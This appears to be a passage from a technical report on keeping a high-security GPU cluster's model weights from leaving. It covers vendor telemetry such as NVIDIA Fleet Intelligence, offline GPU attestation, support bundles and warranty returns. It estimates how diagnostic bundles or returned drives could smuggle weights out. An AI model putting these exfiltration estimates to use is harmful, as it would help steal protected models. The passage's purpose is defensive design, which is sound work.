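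The most serious loss is the ability to acknowledge alarms. In an ordinary system, an engineer who accepts an alarm stops it from repeating and shows colleagues that someone is handling it. Over a one-way link, the outside screen can mark an alarm as accepted, but the staff inside can't tell whether anyone has seen it. Urgent alarms therefore need a rule that works without a reply over the link. For example, the rule could require the operations desk to phone the site within ten minutes. If no call comes, the staff inside assume that the message didn't arrive and phone the desk themselves.

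## Replacing vendor dashboards, attestation and outside support

Commercial monitoring services depend on replies, which a one-way link blocks. NVIDIA Fleet Intelligence is a useful example because anyone can read its settings and the source code of its agent, the program that runs on each GPU node. The agent streams readings to NVIDIA's cloud, where the service displays the customer's GPUs, sends alerts and suggests repairs. The service became generally available in 2026, and NVIDIA offers it free to owners, operators and cloud tenants of its data center GPUs.

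### What Fleet Intelligence sends by default

NVIDIA's *Configuration* gives three schedules.

| Data | Default | Allowed range |
|---|---|---|
| Metrics, events, machine details and health checks | Every minute | 1 second to 24 hours |
| Inventory | Every hour | 5 minutes or longer |
| Attestation, a proof that the GPU runs genuine firmware | Every 24 hours | 5 minutes or longer |

If each export were 12.6 kB, the size of one of Lablup's scrapes, a cluster of 12,500 nodes would send 21 Mbit/s, over 2,000 times the capacity of the 9,600 bit/s health link (author's arithmetic).

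An agent has to enroll before it can export anything. NVIDIA's *Usage* describes the procedure. An administrator gives the agent a service account key, which the agent sends to NVIDIA's server in exchange for a token, a signed piece of text that identifies the agent in later messages. The agent stores the token along with the addresses for metrics, logs and nonces. A nonce is a random number used only once. The GPU includes it in its signed attestation data so that an intruder can't pass off old data as new.

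The design therefore needs inbound traffic for the token, the nonce, and the replies that determine whether the agent retries a failed export. A data diode would block all of it. NVIDIA's *Troubleshooting* also instructs operators to confirm that the agent can reach the service over HTTPS, the encrypted web protocol, so every machine in a Weight Enclave would have a path to the internet.

### Reducing the export, or keeping it inside

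**Switching off fields.** The operator can exclude metrics, events, machine details or health checks with one setting each, and can disable single components such as NVLink monitoring. Events are the riskiest to send because, according to the release notes in NVIDIA's *Fleet Intelligence*, the service analyzes XID codes from the raw kernel message, which is free text. Without events, though, the service can't group related codes and recommend a repair. The settings limit what an uncompromised node sends, but they don't prevent theft, because they are in a file on the node and an intruder who controls the node can switch everything back on.

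**Lengthening the intervals** can lose data by accident. By default, each export covers only the last minute of metrics and events. If an operator changes the export interval to an hour but doesn't change that window, 59 of every 60 minutes of data would apparently never reach the service. NVIDIA's sample configuration exports every two minutes and doesn't change the window. Widening the window to match the interval keeps the data complete but hardly reduces the volume. To send much less, the operator also has to take readings less often, which makes the internal record coarser too.

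The health link can't carry every node's snapshot even at the longest interval, once a day. At 12.6 kB per node, the snapshots total 158 MB a day, and the link can carry only 104 MB (author's arithmetic).

The agent can send its exports through a proxy, a computer that forwards traffic for others. The exports are encrypted, so an ordinary proxy can read only their destination and size. An inspecting proxy decrypts each export, checks it and encrypts it again, which works only if the agent trusts the proxy's certificate. NVIDIA's settings include the proxy's address but no certificate, so administrators would have to test whether adding the certificate to the operating system's trusted list is enough.

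The proxy is a stronger control than the settings on the node because an intruder on the node can't change the proxy's rules. But the values it lets through can still hide data. To prevent that, the proxy would have to round the values, drop the labels and send at a fixed rate. Its output would then resemble the summary record, which NVIDIA's service isn't built to read. However much it filtered, the proxy would still violate the SL5 draft's ban on external connections.

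**Offline operation.** NVIDIA (2026) released the agent under an open-source license with an offline mode that writes data to local files. The operator has to specify how long to collect, and NVIDIA's example lasts five minutes, so the mode suits a single investigation better than daily monitoring. For daily use, a site can leave the agent unenrolled and have its internal Prometheus server scrape the agent's metrics page. Only programs on the same node can reach that page by default, so the operator has to open it to the internal network.

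Remote export is optional in NVIDIA's *Architecture*, and the agent assesses each component's health on the node, so the basic checks work without the cloud. The agent keeps its own records for only 24 hours by default, so the site has to store the history in its own database. Data leaves the building only if someone carries the files out. The table lists what the site gives up and the author's suggested replacements.

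| Cloud feature | Replacement inside | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Dashboard and health history | Prometheus and Grafana | Staff have to build and maintain it |
| Alerts by email, Slack or webhook | Prometheus alert rules and an internal mail server | Recipients have to be inside |
| Grouping of XID codes, with recommended repairs | A copy of NVIDIA's XID catalog | Staff have to write the rules and update them |
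| Checks against NVIDIA's list of known vulnerabilities | An imported copy of the list | The copy is as old as the last import |
| Inventory reports signed by NVIDIA | Local inventory | No outside signature |
| Fault patterns from other customers | None | Complete |

The loss in the last row is the hardest to judge. NVIDIA plans to gather anonymous fault signals from all its customers, more than any single site could collect, and use them in models that predict and classify failures. At Lablup's failure rate, 100,000 monitored GPUs would have as many failures in seven hours as Lablup's cluster had in 55 days (author's arithmetic). Lablup found no consistent warning sign in 10 failures, but a company with thousands of examples might find one.

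NVIDIA presented its prediction models as part of future releases, so nobody can yet measure how much they help. If it offers them only through its cloud, a closed site will have to do without them. NVIDIA also adds health checks based on experience with its own fleet of hundreds of thousands of GPUs. A closed site can import these checks with new software versions, because an egress limit doesn't block incoming updates.

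### When the cloud provider monitors by default

NVIDIA announced Fleet Intelligence as opt-in, and it sends nothing until a customer installs it. Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE), a service for running software on Google's servers, instead sends GPU metrics from new clusters to Google's Cloud Monitoring service by default, starting with version 1.32.1. On older versions, the customer has to turn this on, so someone who replaces an old cluster with a new one could start exporting GPU metrics without deciding to.

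Customers can leave the GPU package out of the cluster's monitoring settings, or replace it with a self-managed exporter and choose which metrics it exports. They also control some of the labels. Every reading includes the names of the container, its pod (a group of containers that run together) and its namespace (the section of the cluster it belongs to). A namespace named after an unreleased model would appear on each temperature reading, so neutral names are a sensible precaution.

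Turning off the export reduces what appears in Cloud Monitoring but does little to protect weights, because Google owns the servers. Google can measure their power and temperature without the customer's exporter, and the customer can't install a slow wire to limit outbound data or search the building for other ways data could leave.

### Attestation without a connection

Attestation shows that a GPU is genuine and that its firmware is the version its manufacturer released. NVIDIA's *Architecture Overview* outlines three steps:

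1. The GPU measures its firmware, hardware configuration and current state, and signs the results with a key tied to the chip. These signed measurements are called evidence.
2. A verifier obtains the reference values, which are the measurements that a correct GPU should produce. NVIDIA generates and signs them for each release of its drivers and firmware.
3. The verifier compares the two. It also checks that NVIDIA hasn't revoked any of the certificates involved, as it might if a key had leaked.

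By default, Fleet Intelligence sends the evidence to NVIDIA's Remote Attestation Service, which returns a pass or a fail. The feature works on Blackwell and Vera Rubin GPUs but not on the older Hopper GPUs. According to the privacy notice in NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its reference-value service, the company collects IP addresses and each GPU's unique identity. A site that attests every GPU daily therefore reveals to NVIDIA how many it has and roughly when it adds or removes them. Evidence is also hard to send safely through a filtered link, because a signature looks like random data and a format check can't distinguish it from stolen data.

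The comparison can run inside the boundary. NVIDIA's *Introduction* to its attestation command-line tool lists local verification as the default, and the tool can save evidence to a file for another machine to check. A separate verifier inside the boundary could choose the nonce, send it to the node and check the evidence that comes back, so an intruder on the node would have no control over the verdict. NVIDIA also has a standalone verifier, but that program's *Introduction* discourages using it alone in production and recommends the software kit on which the command-line tool is built.

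In the standard arrangement in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier*, the local verifier still contacts NVIDIA's cloud for the reference values and the status of the certificates.

**Reference values** are easy to bring in. NVIDIA's *Configuration Guide* shows that the software can read them from a local folder, and its *Reference Integrity Measurements (RIM) Guide* gives a command for manually downloading the file for a particular driver version. Staff can download the files on an outside computer and carry them in with each driver or firmware update. Checking NVIDIA's signature on the files reveals any tampering along the way.

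**Revocation** is harder because the verifier checks individual certificates with a server, through the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), rather than using a list that staff could download once. The sample reply in NVIDIA's *API Documentation*, from 2024, is valid for one day. The sample command saves the reply to a file and omits the nonce, so the reply isn't tied to a single request. In principle, staff could collect replies each day outside the restricted network, carry them in and load them onto an internal server, since the command-line tool lets operators change the OCSP server address.

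This is an inference from the documents, and NVIDIA doesn't present it as a procedure. It would also be laborious, because 100,000 GPUs would need 100,000 fresh replies a day if each GPU's own certificate needs one. The software kit can cache replies for a set time, but NVIDIA's *OCSP Client* describes the cache as a layer over an ordinary client, which normally needs a connection to fill it.

NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes Trust Outpost, a product that runs on the customer's premises, stores both reference values and revocation data, and is meant to suit sites with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it. However, the setup in NVIDIA's *Trust Outpost (Optional)* includes a key for logging in to the company's attestation services, so before signing, a closed site should have NVIDIA demonstrate how the stored data gets updated without a connection.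 NVIDIA's *Appendix A. Validated Configuration Profile Template*, a configuration template for protecting proprietary models, allows a local store in place of a connection to NVIDIA and denies general internet access.

Local attestation has two drawbacks. If the site imports revocation data weekly, it may trust a revoked certificate for up to a week, and the verifier may reject replies older than a day, so staff need to test first whether it accepts week-old replies. The site also loses an independent check. An intruder can't forge NVIDIA's signed reference values but could give the verifier old ones, which match outdated firmware with a known flaw. The verifier should keep its own list of permitted versions and require two people to change it.

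Attestation details don't need to leave the cluster. If a GPU fails attestation, the scheduler cordons its node, and the outside screen shows the node as cordoned with the fault class "other".

### Support cases

When staff inside can't explain a fault, they turn to the manufacturer. Its support team will often ask for a diagnostic bundle, which is a compressed archive of logs, settings and error records from the faulty machine. Sending a 20 MB bundle over the 9,600 bit/s health link would take 4.6 hours, or about 17 hours if it used only the capacity that the summary record leaves free (author's arithmetic).

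The delay is tolerable, but a bundle could be used to smuggle out model weights. At 20 MB, it is large enough to hold a small adapter. A 12,500-node cluster can have up to 29 interruptions a day, and if each produced a bundle, 580 MB would leave daily. A thief who had compressed 1 TB of weights a hundredfold could then send them all out in about 17 days (author's arithmetic). Bundles are also hard to inspect, because staff have to unpack the compressed archive first, and even 20 MB of plain text is thousands of pages.

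The site can answer a support request in three other ways (the entries are the author's assessment).

| Method | What could leave | What support loses | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed extract | A few kilobytes that somebody has read | Anything staff didn't think to include | Hours for each round of questions |
| Encrypted disc or drive | As much as it holds | Little | A day or more |
| Vendor engineer inside | What the engineer remembers or writes down | Contact with colleagues and company systems | Days with clearance, weeks without |

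Reviewed log extracts should be the normal way to get outside support. For a GPU fault, the whole XID message, the accompanying codes, the GPU model and the driver version fit in about 2 kB, which takes under two seconds to send. Staff should retype the lines or fill in a form with fixed choices, because copied text can contain invisible characters. An extract may leave out the cause of the fault, since support teams often find it in a part of the log that nobody thought relevant. Each extra question requires another review, and after two or three rounds it may be quicker to bring a support engineer to the data.

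Encrypting a drive protects the bundle if a courier loses the drive, but it doesn't stop stolen data from leaving inside the bundle, because the recipient decrypts everything. Capacity also matters, because a 1 TB drive could carry the whole uncompressed model, while a write-once CD holds only about 700 MB. Staff should add the disc's full capacity to the bandwidth account, even if the bundle fills a small part of it.

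Memory dumps should never leave the site, so a vendor who needs one has to send an engineer to read it there. The engineer should use a computer that stays in the building and already has the vendor's diagnostic tools on it. This works only if the site arranges the engineer's clearance before anything breaks, and the purchase contract is the best place to require that.

### Returning failed parts

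Hardware returned under warranty can carry data out of the cluster. The risk depends mainly on whether the part keeps its contents without power. GPU memory and a node's main memory normally lose their contents soon after losing power. Solid-state drives keep theirs, which may include checkpoints containing the model's weights. The following rules are the author's proposal.

| Part | Keeps data without power? | Treatment |
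|---|---|---|
| Solid-state drive | Yes, up to its full capacity | Never return; destroy on site |
| GPU or GPU board | A little, in firmware and error-record chips | Leave unpowered, then return, or destroy at the strictest sites |
| Network card, management controller | A little, in firmware chips | Same as for a GPU |
| Main memory module | Normally no | Leave unpowered, then return |
| Power supply, fan, cable | Little or none | Inspect and return |

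Firmware chips are too small to hold the weights of a large model, but one chip can easily hold encryption keys or a page of training methods. An operator worried about those secrets has to destroy the part or remove its chips, and either may void the warranty. If a 100,000-GPU cluster had to replace three GPUs a day at $30,000 each, forgoing returns would cost about $33 million a year (author's arithmetic, on assumed figures). An operator with less strict needs could return the GPUs and destroy only the drives.

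Manufacturers usually require the site to run a field diagnostic program before returning a part. The program can run inside the site, but its log is also subject to the egress limit. The contract should let the site submit only the part's serial number and the program's result code, and keep the full log on site for a vendor engineer to read there. It should also let the site keep failed drives and still receive replacements. Without these terms, the site would have to choose between its warranty and its egress limit each time a part failed.

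### Five companies on one timeline

Lablup's start-up problem is a serious argument for sharing data with outside companies. Five organizations used shared metrics to cut the loading time from over eight hours to under eight minutes. SK Telecom handled cloud operations, Upstage developed the model, Lablup supplied the scheduling software, NVIDIA the hardware and VAST Data the storage. Lablup concludes that no team could have found the cause alone.

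The cause spanned more than one company's area. Small, scattered requests from 60 nodes together overloaded the part of the storage system that tracks files. The application logs showed only a delay, and the storage metrics alone didn't show which pattern of requests was responsible. The table breaks the diagnosis into steps, and its last column is the author's judgement.

| Step | What it required | Could it happen inside? |
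|---|---|---|
| Notice that loading took hours | Application logs | Yes |
| Put application, scheduler, network and storage metrics on one timeline | Data from every layer | Yes, in the internal database |
| See that large continuous reads were arriving as small random ones | Knowledge of the storage system and the model's software | Yes, with a storage specialist present |
| Split the data files among the workers | The model's developers | Yes |
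| Delete files in the background and adjust how storage reads ahead | The storage supplier | Probably, although any new code would have to pass inspection first |

Every measurement in the table came from the cluster or its storage, so none of the steps required data to leave. People from different companies examined the data together. Lablup's evidence supports combining data across layers, which is still possible when outbound data is restricted. The evidence that several organizations must be involved is weaker, because nobody tested whether one team with all the metrics and a good storage engineer would have found the same answer. This is also a single case, and Lablup sells the software that managed the cluster.

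The objection still matters because a boundary makes it slower to bring in the right people. An eight-hour start-up on 60 nodes wastes 3,840 GPU-hours. If a 100,000-GPU cluster sat idle for a week while a storage engineer waited for clearance, it would lose 16.8 million GPU-hours (author's arithmetic). A supplier with a small copy of the system would probably have seen nothing wrong, because the fault appeared only at full scale. The site should clear engineers from its storage, network and GPU suppliers in advance and have them on site when the cluster first runs at full size.
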